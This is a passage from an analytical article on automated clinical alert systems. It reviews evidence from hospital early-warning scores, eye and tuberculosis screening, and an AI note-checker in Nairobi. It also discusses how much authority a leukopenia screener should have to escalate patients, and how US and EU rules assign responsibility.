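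Pennic calls the PPV of a score above 60 "high" but gives no figure. The earlier death rate allows a rough estimate. If 23% of the patients who reached the threshold died when no alert went out, the score's PPV for death was about 23%, and its PPV for serious deterioration was presumably higher. Setting A, the more sensitive cut-off in the leukopenia example, had a PPV of 9%.

#### Can the design credit the alerts?

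A comparison of patients before and after a change also includes the effects of everything else that changed. The odds of death fell by about 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after adjustment for differences in risk. The later patients therefore seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with, and adjustment can remove only the differences that the hospitals recorded.

The hospitals were also still moving to Epic's record system when they introduced the alerts. A new system may change how often nurses record vital signs, and each new reading gives the score another chance to cross 60. If more patients with brief, harmless peaks were classed as high-risk, the death rate among high-risk patients would fall even if the alerts saved nobody. Deaths among all inpatients would be a better test. In 2024 the hospital group told Becker's that these had fallen by 15%, or about 100 deaths, but it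 had not yet tested that figure for statistical significance.

For every 1,000 high-risk stays, there were 122 more with a team call and 45 fewer deaths, or about 33 fewer after adjustment. For the extra calls alone to explain this drop, the team would have had to save the lives of more than a quarter of the extra patients it saw, which would be remarkable. Some of the benefit may have come from the team reaching other patients sooner when staff would have called about them anyway. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff training, greater awareness and the alerts.

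The alerts probably helped, since they clearly changed what staff did, and more patients got an expert assessment. But we can't tell from the study how much of the 18% is due to them.

If each extra call took about an hour, as a typical team visit did in the Seoul hospital described below, the team would spend about 120 more hours on calls per 1,000 high-risk stays. That time would be well spent if the calls prevented even a few deaths, though someone would have to look after the team's other patients meanwhile.

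### More alerts can lower a death rate by themselves

The 1,989-bed Samsung Medical Center in Seoul started a similar system in August 2016, described in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021). Whenever a nurse enters a patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness, software calculates a score. If the score is 7 or more, the software calls out the emergency team by text message. Ward staff do not get the message, but they can see the score on their patient list.

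The median time from the first abnormal sign to the team's activation fell from 60 minutes to 34. Among patients with scores of at least 7, the death rate fell from 38.5% to 27.2%, and unplanned admissions to intensive care fell from 71.8% to 41.2%. The periods before and after the change each lasted 41 months, so patient numbers are directly comparable.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen with a score of 7 or more | 639 | 957 |
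| Patients who needed only advice | 85 | 357 |
| Patients counted in the death rate | 567 | 850 |
| Deaths | 218 | 231 |
| Death rate | 38.5% | 27.2% |

Deaths rose slightly, but the death rate fell because the team saw half again as many patients and few of the additional ones died. Before 2016, the team saw patients only when someone was worried enough to phone. The automated alert added many who turned out to need little help, and patients who needed only advice account for 272 of the 318 extra.

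The alerts may still have helped. Before the change, some patients with a score of 7 may have died without anyone calling the team, and the hospital's register would not include them because it covers only patients the team saw. If there were many such patients, the alerts may have saved a lot of lives. To find out, the researchers would need the death rate among all ward patients who reached 7, including those the team never saw.

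The burden of these alerts was small, as the team saw about 23 newly flagged patients a month. Nearly four in ten needed only advice. In a hospital, giving that advice takes a short walk and perhaps an hour, but the same share of unnecessary evacuation flights would be much harder to accept.

### Fairer comparisons

Counting deaths among everyone on the ward gives a rate that flagging more people can't dilute. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports this rate for two ward areas in a British district hospital, where an electronic system relayed abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. After the system was introduced, notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and deaths fell from 173 to 147, or from 8.1% to 6.5% of patients. Because this was a before-and-after study, better care in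 general could explain the fall.

A cleverer design compares patients just above and just below the threshold, which researchers could also do with laboratory limits. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to 9,938 patients, using the same Epic score as the New Jersey hospitals. The alerts prompted nurses and doctors on four general medical units to work out a plan together, and the intervention reduced the risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points.

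That study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, along with transfer to intensive care and cardiac arrest. In New Jersey, the alert was meant to trigger such calls, so an increase was a sign of success. The same score can therefore raise or lower the number of escalations, depending on who receives the alert. Where the ward's own staff received it, they may have solved the problem before the rapid response team was needed.

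Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports a study of 2,740 patients at a New York hospital. Researchers sent alerts in some units and withheld them in others. Patients in the units with alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. The researchers did not assign the units at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

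The strongest evidence comes from a trial in which automated alerts were acted on without a specialist. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in the units with an early warning system, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* also found that the rate of unplanned transfers to intensive care was about 25% higher in the units with the system.

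This trial is good evidence that an automated warning can save lives in a hospital. But its software relied on nurses' notes, and nurses tend to check patients and write notes more often when they are worried. A remote clinic with one health worker produces few such notes. In all of these hospitals, skilled staff also examined the patient before anyone decided on treatment. The New Jersey and Seoul alerts didn't need a specialist's approval, but they brought a specialist to the patient.

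### Triage in emergency departments

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of software and remote services that help emergency department triage nurses quickly decide which patients should see a doctor first. It estimated that, for every 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and produce 45 to 120 more false escalations.

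The researchers calculated these numbers rather than observing them in a hospital. They combined sensitivity and specificity from the few studies that reported them at a stated threshold with the prevalence of critical illness, which they typically assumed to be 5% to 10% of visits when a study did not report it. Depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired, there would be between 1.2 and 10 additional false escalations for each additional critically ill patient found. The leukopenia example treated finding one more patient as worth 40 false escalations, so this ratio would be very favorable by that standard, and an unnecessary move up the queue does much less harm than an unnecessary flight.

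Most of the evidence that the software works is about how well it ranks patients. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who becomes critically ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.89 for the software and 0.74 to 0.80 for ordinary triage. A better ranking is useful, but AUC averages over all thresholds and a department has to pick one. A program with a higher AUC may be worse at the threshold the department can manage.

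Only one of the 14 prediction studies the reviewers assessed had a low risk of bias. Hinson and colleagues studied AI-assisted triage in real use at several hospitals, but they compared results before and after the software was introduced, with no control group. The review supports trying this software alongside a triage nurse, but it can't yet show that patients do better.

#### When the patient receives the alert

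Some triage tools advise patients directly, so no clinician sees the alert unless the patient acts on it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that such tools gave advice that was too urgent in 8% to 29% of cases and not urgent enough in 2% to 17%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the software, but studies this small could easily miss rare harms. The 8% figure, for example, came from 10 of 126 assessments.

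Six of those ten patients intended to follow the advice. In another study in the review, 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some may have sensibly concluded that the tool was wrong, and others may have been unable to go.

### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

Automated screening for diabetic eye disease is the best-known case of software making a diagnosis without a specialist. High blood sugar can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness, but early treatment works well. A nurse or assistant photographs the retina, software checks the image for damage, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

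*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the main trials. In the first, Abràmoff and colleagues tested a system now called LumineticsCore on 900 patients at American primary-care offices. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and could read the images of 96.1% of patients. Because of this trial, it became the first diagnostic AI that US regulators authorised for use without a clinician interpreting the result.

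At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would flag 87 of them and 84 healthy people, a PPV of about 51%. A wrong referral usually means one unnecessary visit to an eye clinic. The disease also develops over months or years, so a patient who can't go this week can generally go next month, whereas a patient with almost no neutrophils may not be able to wait a day.

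#### The Thai clinics

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of 11 clinics in Thailand that had begun using the company's eye-screening software. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The software could reply within minutes, but it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images for low quality. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly for photography. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another hospital, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

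Poor equipment thus caused false alarms that no measurement of the software's accuracy would have revealed. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on a long, unnecessary journey. Slow internet connections also caused queues, and at one clinic a two-hour failure cut the number of patients screened that day from about 200 to 100.

In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues showed in 2022 that the software could work well in Thailand. For sight-threatening eye disease, it had a sensitivity of 91.4%, a specificity of 95.4% and a PPV of 79%. Yet the sites referred 31.5% of all patients, because an unreadable image or poor eyesight also led to a referral. An operator who used only the software's accuracy to plan specialist appointments would have booked far too few. Retina specialists also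 checked the results, so the study doesn't show how the software would have performed alone.

Clinics using a leukopenia screener would face the same choice whenever it could not produce a count. If every failed test led to a flight, the clinics with the worst equipment would send the largest number of healthy people. But never flying patients out after a failed test would miss those whose samples are hardest to read, including some whose tests failed because their counts were very low.

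### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Software that reads chest X-rays gives each image a score for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for X-rays of people aged 15 or over. A score above a threshold triggers an alert, and the person normally gives a sample of sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs, for a test that looks for the bacterium's DNA. This second test usually decides whether treatment starts.

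The WHO did not set a single threshold, so a screening programme can choose its own. It can test the sputum of a group of local people, whatever their X-ray scores, then see how many cases each threshold would miss and how many sputum tests it would require. Programmes that can afford few tests have to choose a higher threshold. Any programme may have to choose again after a software update, because a new version can give the same X-ray a different score.

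In a 2021 study, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues compared five such programs on about 24,000 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had a sputum test, so the researchers could count the missed cases. All five programs were more accurate than the local radiologists, and the better ones could have halved the number of sputum tests while still finding 90% of the people with tuberculosis.

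About 15% of the people tested in Dhaka had tuberculosis. The WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Among 1,000 people like those in Dhaka, software that just met this target would flag 135 people with tuberculosis and 255 without it, a PPV of 35%. In a village where 5 people in 1,000 had the disease, it would flag about 4 or 5 of them and nearly 300 others, a PPV of 1.5%. So many false positives are tolerable only because the next step is a laboratory test of a sputum sample, and it would be indefensible to start everyone above the threshold on months of antibiotics instead.

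Some people miss the second test because they can't cough up any sputum or go home before anyone collects it. If 70% of the people flagged complete the test, a screener with 90% sensitivity finds at most 63% of cases. A trial in Blantyre, Malawi, published by Peter MacPherson and colleagues in 2021, shows the advantage of doing everything in one visit. Adults with a cough had a computer-read X-ray, an HIV test and, if the X-ray score was high, a sputum test. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. Few people in the trial needed treatment, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

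### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a program that uses a large language model to read visit notes and warn the clinician about possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

The designers tried to limit interruptions. The program checks the notes only at certain points, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis, and then shows a colour. Green means the program found no problems, and yellow comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. Only red, which signals a possible danger to the patient, opens a message that the clinician has to view, though the clinician still decides what to do about it.

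Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. The researchers also ran the program silently for the comparison group, which let them see what clinicians did without warnings. About 40% of visits in that group ended with a red concern unresolved. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share fell to about 20% after Penda coached them and tracked how they responded.

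This suggests that clinicians will respond to warnings that are fairly selective and come with support from managers. The evidence that patients' health improved is weaker. When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged written notes, so part of the improvement may have been in how the notes were written. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

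Most of AI Consult's false alarms take a clinician a minute to read. A patient would be worse off only if the clinician accepted bad advice. When a screener escalates cases by itself, nobody can reject the advice.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

When a hospital's rapid response team finds a patient well, it goes back to its unit, but in a remote setting much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the patient's family. Even in Denmark, the patients in Friis-Hansen's study lived a median of 49 kilometres from their cancer clinic, a 48-minute drive each way. People in places without good roads or cars have much longer journeys, and often someone has to go with them.

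Suppose each false alert in the leukopenia example takes a patient and one relative away from work for three days, so the family loses six days' wages. Setting B, the stricter cut-off, produces about five false alerts a week, which cost families 30 days' wages in total. Setting A produces about 50, which cost them 300. These losses don't appear in the operator's accounts, so an operator who weighs missed cases against only the price of flights will choose a cut-off that is too sensitive for the people being screened.

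An unneeded trip may also use the only aircraft or ambulance, which could harm someone unconnected to the screening, such as a woman in labour.

If the alert leads to antibiotics instead of a journey, the patient stays at home but faces other risks. Stramel-Stafford and colleagues mention side effects, a severe bowel infection called *Clostridioides difficile* colitis, and the spread of resistant bacteria. They also found that the protocol's antibiotics targeted more kinds of bacteria than most patients needed. Only three of their 130 patients had an infection that called for vancomycin, a powerful antibiotic. A single dose while a second blood count is on its way seems a reasonable risk for someone with a fever after chemotherapy, but a full course would not be reasonable for every healthy person with a low reading.

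False alarms can also make people less willing to travel next time. A woman having six cycles of chemotherapy might get several alerts in a few months, and after one wasted journey her family may decide to wait and see. Thai nurses were discouraging patients even before any such journey. A hospital can respond to alarm fatigue among staff by retraining nurses or changing their workload, but it has little influence over a family that has stopped believing the clinic.

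### Does the patient get there?

A correct alert helps only if the patient reaches treatment in time. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that, in an American trial by Wolf and colleagues, automated screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%. According to the trial's own 2024 report, 16 of the 25 with an abnormal result (64%) went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% after an ordinary referral in the comparison group. The other nine did not go.

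This matters a lot in the leukopenia example, where the table is based on the assumption that people with and without severe leukopenia are equally likely to complete the journey.

| Flagged people who reach hospital | Setting B: cases treated a week | Setting B: wasted journeys | Setting A: cases treated a week | Setting A: wasted journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3 | 2.9 | 30 |
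| 90% | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 45 |

If only 40% of people complete the journey, switching to the more sensitive setting A results in 0.3 more treated cases and 18 more wasted journeys a week. Keeping setting B and raising completion to 60% results in 0.8 more treated cases and one more wasted journey. Paying for bus fares, a relative's lodging or a nurse who phones the next morning may therefore save more lives than buying a better device.

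Sick people may be more willing to travel than healthy ones, which would reduce wasted journeys. But a person with very few neutrophils can feel well until a fever starts, and by then a day's journey may be too long. People who can't afford to stop work are also likely to stay at home, whatever their neutrophil count.

An operator can find out whether alerts lead to treatment by recording, for each one, whether the patient left for care, arrived, had a second count and received antibiotics, and how many hours each step took. A screener's own records stop when it sends the alert, so without this follow-up a region could have a device with 95% sensitivity and never learn that most of the people it correctly flagged went untreated.

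## What limits can be put on a screener's authority to escalate?

An operator can let a screener take some steps by itself and make it wait for a person before others. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) describe such arrangements with a five-level scale. The right-hand column below applies their scale to leukopenia.

| Level | Name | A leukopenia screener at this level |
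|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the health worker an ANC of 0.4 |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Advises a nurse to arrange a transfer |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a referral and flight request, which go out only when a person approves them |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the patient by itself if the count is below the cut-off |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Decides over several days when to retest, treat and transfer, and changes the plan as results come in |

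Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the software acts without anyone approving that case at the time. A health worker who approves every flight because she has no way to judge the requests is not giving informed approval, so her screener is effectively at A3, even if the operator calls it A2.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) assign a level to each action, not to the whole device, so one screener could request a second blood sample at A3 and a flight at A2. Their criteria for choosing between levels were written for machines that physically handle patients. They argue that a machine's authority should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or make up for it, and on whether the possible harm is bounded. An unnecessary finger-prick easily meets these conditions. A dispatcher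 can cancel an unnecessary flight until take-off, but after that the seat and the hours cannot be recovered.

Both papers propose schemes, but neither shows that delegated action is safe. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and that independent researchers still have to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also separates what software can do from what a clinic lets it do. Greater accuracy may justify giving a screener more authority, but the screener can also be useful without any.

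A screener's authority can also vary by patient. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that AI act alone only on cases that meet set criteria, and support clinicians with the rest. A leukopenia screener might request a flight itself for a feverish chemotherapy patient with an ANC of 0.1, and ask a doctor about everyone else.

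### Rules for a single alert

A second sample before transfer would expose most clots, mix-ups and diluted samples, though a second test can also wrongly clear someone who is in danger. The small analysers take about five minutes, so the delay is short if the patient is still in the clinic. But the patient may have gone home, or the clinic may have run out of cuvettes, and a rule that always requires two low counts would leave a true case waiting indefinitely. The rule needs a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which a person decides on the first count alone.

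A patient with a fever and a low white count should not wait even an hour, so the operator could let the screener escalate these cases at once. This would prevent deaths from delayed antibiotics, but dengue and some other viral infections cause the same combination, and in an outbreak the rule could fill the aircraft with patients who don't need antibiotics. Where the clinic can manage both, it would be safer for the rule to trigger a first dose on site and a call to a doctor. Fever should speed up an escalation but never be required for one. The rule would do harm if health workers took a normal temperature as permission to wait, because paracetamol and steroids can hide a fever, and a patient with almost no neutrophils may not have one yet.

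Two tiers of urgency would keep patients who can wait from taking seats that more urgent cases need. For example, the upper tier could include anyone with an ANC below 0.2, and anyone below 0.5 with a fever. People between 0.2 and 0.5 who feel well would go in the lower tier and get a phone call and another count the next day. Staff may neglect the lower tier, which is dangerous because a woman with an ANC of 0.4 eight days after chemotherapy may have 0.1 on day ten. If she has had no second count after 24 hours, the software could move her to the upper tier, though someone should phone first in case she is well and forgot to come.

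A weekly cap on alerts protects staff and aircraft from overload, but the next patient after the cap is reached gets no help, however low their count is. The software should still report that patient.

 

A cap is more useful as a warning that something has changed. Setting B, the stricter cut-off in the earlier example, averages nine alerts a week and would produce 20 or more by chance only about once in 18 years. Twenty alerts in a week would suggest a bad batch of cuvettes, a faulty device or an outbreak. The software could then pass every case to a person instead of sending requests itself. Liu and Liu propose controls of this kind, which withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions supporting it no longer hold.

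### A remote specialist with a deadline

A doctor on the telephone can ask about fever, recent drugs and earlier counts, which would prevent many of the errors that a second sample can't. At ten minutes each, the alerts from setting B would take the doctor about an hour and a half a week, and those from the more sensitive setting A about nine hours. An hour and a half of a doctor's time costs little compared with nine flights. Where a doctor is reliably available, a region seems to have little to gain by moving from A2 to A3.

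The doctor may not answer within, say, 30 minutes. If the software keeps waiting, the patient may suffer the same fate as the man on warfarin whose result reached only an answering service. If it sends the patient anyway, it has A3 authority mainly at night and on holidays, when the fewest people are available to notice a mistake. The emergency department in Reno avoided this choice by having a pharmacist order antibiotics if the doctor had not done so within 15 minutes. A region could likewise name a second doctor and then an experienced flight nurse as backups, and let the software act only if nobody answers.

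A reviewer may also approve requests without thinking about them. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that prepares routine work for clinicians but requires extra effort from them at high-risk steps. For example, the referral form could make the doctor enter the patient's temperature and last known count before approving a flight. This would add about a minute to each case, and a hurried doctor could still enter the numbers without considering them.

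### When the screener is unsure

A screener can also abstain, giving no advice when its answer is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. They have usually tested it in simulations that assume that when it does, people decide as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

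The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. For each patient, they decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician saw nine cases from a pool of 45, the first three without AI.

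For the other six cases, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions. The other 134 saw a version that withheld the incorrect predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only decisions where the researchers had marked the model's prediction as potentially harmful.

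| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions undid nearly all of the increase in unneeded treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Compared with clinicians working alone, those who saw the message missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments. Their overall accuracy was also lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

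Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn attention to the other diseases. This second explanation would not apply to a screener that looks only for leukopenia, so the effect there might be smaller. The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only two among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

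The experiment is an imperfect guide to real clinics. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later misses. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a real device has to estimate when it is wrong. The clinicians were also answering an online survey rather than seeing patients.

Even so, a blank result can be harmful, because a health worker who reads "no result" may send the patient home. The screen should probably show the next step, such as taking a new sample at once and phoning a doctor if the patient has a fever or recently had chemotherapy. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such instructions, so the operator would need to.

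### When the connection fails

If the connection fails, a dispatcher can't distinguish a lost flight request from a day without alerts. The device could send a test message every hour, and the dispatcher could phone the clinic if one doesn't arrive. While the connection is down, the screener should drop to A1 and tell the health worker to use a radio or satellite phone and to follow a written rule for starting antibiotics.

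A health worker used to automatic bookings may assume that the aircraft is coming. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from a March presentation, describes this as one form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because nothing prompted them. The screen therefore has to state clearly that no request has gone out. Stored requests may also all go out hours later, when the patients have already travelled or recovered, so each request should expire after a set time unless someone confirms it again.

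### Recording alerts without sending them

Before giving a screener any authority, an operator can run a silent trial, in which the software records the alerts it would have sent without sending them. Patients receive their usual care, and a laboratory counts a second sample from each person the software flags. Twelve weeks at setting B would produce about 108 alerts, enough to estimate a PPV of 45% to within about nine percentage points. The trial would also show how often the device fails in that clinic's heat and dust.

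Such a trial can't be fully silent. If the software records an ANC of 0.1 in a feverish child, somebody has to act, so a doctor should check the log at least daily and the most extreme readings should go straight to a clinician. A silent trial also can't show how nurses, dispatchers and families respond to alerts. The operator could learn some of this by running the screener at A2 for several months. If doctors refused a third of its requests and those patients did well without a transfer, then at A3 the screener would have had them flown out needlessly.

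Once alerts go out, the operator needs to keep measuring.

| What to monitor | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | Laboratory count on a sample taken before the patient leaves | A sample taken on arrival may differ because the count has changed |
| Missed cases found later | Hospital and death records, and retests of unflagged people | People who recover or die at home may never appear |
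| Time to treatment | Hours from the reading to the first antibiotic dose | An average leaves out people who never got a dose |
| Completed referrals | Whether each patient reached the hospital | The figure includes people who didn't need to go |
| Alerts ignored | What each recipient did, and why | A correct dismissal can look like neglect |

The operator should decide in advance which results would reduce the screener's authority, and allow for chance when setting those thresholds. Setting B produces about 36 alerts in four weeks, so even if its true PPV stayed at 45%, the measured monthly figure could easily fall between 29% and 61%. One untreated patient with an ANC of 0.1 may be a better reason to suspend automatic requests than a month of low PPV. A software update should lead to another silent trial.

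### Counting the people the screener missed

Missed cases are the hardest to count because clinics rarely retest people whom the screener didn't flag. At setting B, the region's screener finds four of the five people with severe leukopenia each week, a sensitivity of 80%. If only flagged people have a second test, the operator sees four true cases and no missed ones, so the sensitivity appears to be 100%. Statisticians call this overestimate verification bias. If half of the missed patients later arrive at a hospital with an infection, the apparent sensitivity is still 89%.

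Retesting a random sample of unflagged people would remove the bias, but it is inefficient because only about one in 991 of them has the condition. Retesting 100 a week for a year would find about five missed cases. With so few, the operator could say only that sensitivity was probably between 64% and 93%.

The operator could find more missed cases by retesting the people most at risk. In the earlier example, the 100 people each week who had a fever or took a drug that can lower the white-cell count included four of the five true cases. If the screener misses a fifth of cases in this group too, retesting everyone in it who wasn't flagged would find about 42 missed cases a year with roughly the same number of tests. The operator would still need to retest a smaller random sample of everyone else, since the screener might be worse at detecting leukopenia in people with no obvious risk.

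### Who is responsible in the United States?

American law treats some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. To qualify for the exemption, which Congress passed in 2016, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a laboratory test device. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

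A screener that photographs blood cells and counts them fails the first criterion and is a device even at A0. To avoid this, a developer might sell a separate program that reads only the finished count, since the guidance treats a single laboratory result as medical information. That program would very likely still be a device if it turned a low count into an urgent alert or a flight request. The FDA slides classify software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, or if it indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient.

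The January guidance relaxes the rules somewhat. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the FDA still considers urgency under the fourth criterion, because a hurried professional has little time to review the software's reasoning. For example, it would exempt a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends antibiotics for a feverish patient with almost no neutrophils might therefore not qualify, even if antibiotics are the only appropriate option.

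A screener that counts as a device can still act alone if its manufacturer meets the FDA's requirements for that use, as the makers of the diabetic eye screener did. The four criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding.

Neither the guidance nor the criteria settle who must compensate a patient after a missed case or a harmful flight. Under ordinary liability law, which varies by state, a patient might sue the manufacturer, the clinic or a supervising doctor. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing governance frameworks do not make clear who is accountable when AI-supported action contributes to harm. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the American Medical Association holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and its new framework, which is not law, includes four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensing.

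Some doctors think evidence of accuracy can never be enough. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that only clinicians can accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment decision. At A3, an operator could partly meet this objection by naming a doctor who answers for the cut-off and the escalation rules. But that doctor would be responsible for a policy without having weighed any particular patient's circumstances.

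### Who is responsible in the European Union?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the manufacturer, must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as the health service that uses the screener, must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. Those people must be able to override or stop a medical system, but the Act does not require them to approve every case, so it does not prohibit A3.

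Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

A leukopenia screener could fall into two high-risk categories. The first covers AI in products, including medical devices and laboratory tests, that need an outside body's assessment before sale, and its duties start on 2 August 2028. The second covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, and its duties start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that a triage tool that is also a medical device must comply with both sets of duties under the European Commission's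 draft guidelines. A screener that decides who boards an evacuation flight looks much like triage, although the guidelines' own example is an emergency department.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting these requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited.

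The July regulation also extends the AI Act's provisions for real-world testing to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards and other laws on testing. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after they are sold, including a voluntary template.

In the meantime, the EU's existing rules on medical devices and laboratory tests still apply to the manufacturer. A 2024 directive on product liability, which gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, makes explicit that manufacturers can be liable for defective software. An operator can also take on a manufacturer's duties. Under the AI Act, a health service that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. This might happen if the service connected a blood counter sold for use by clinicians to software that books flights without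 consulting a clinician.
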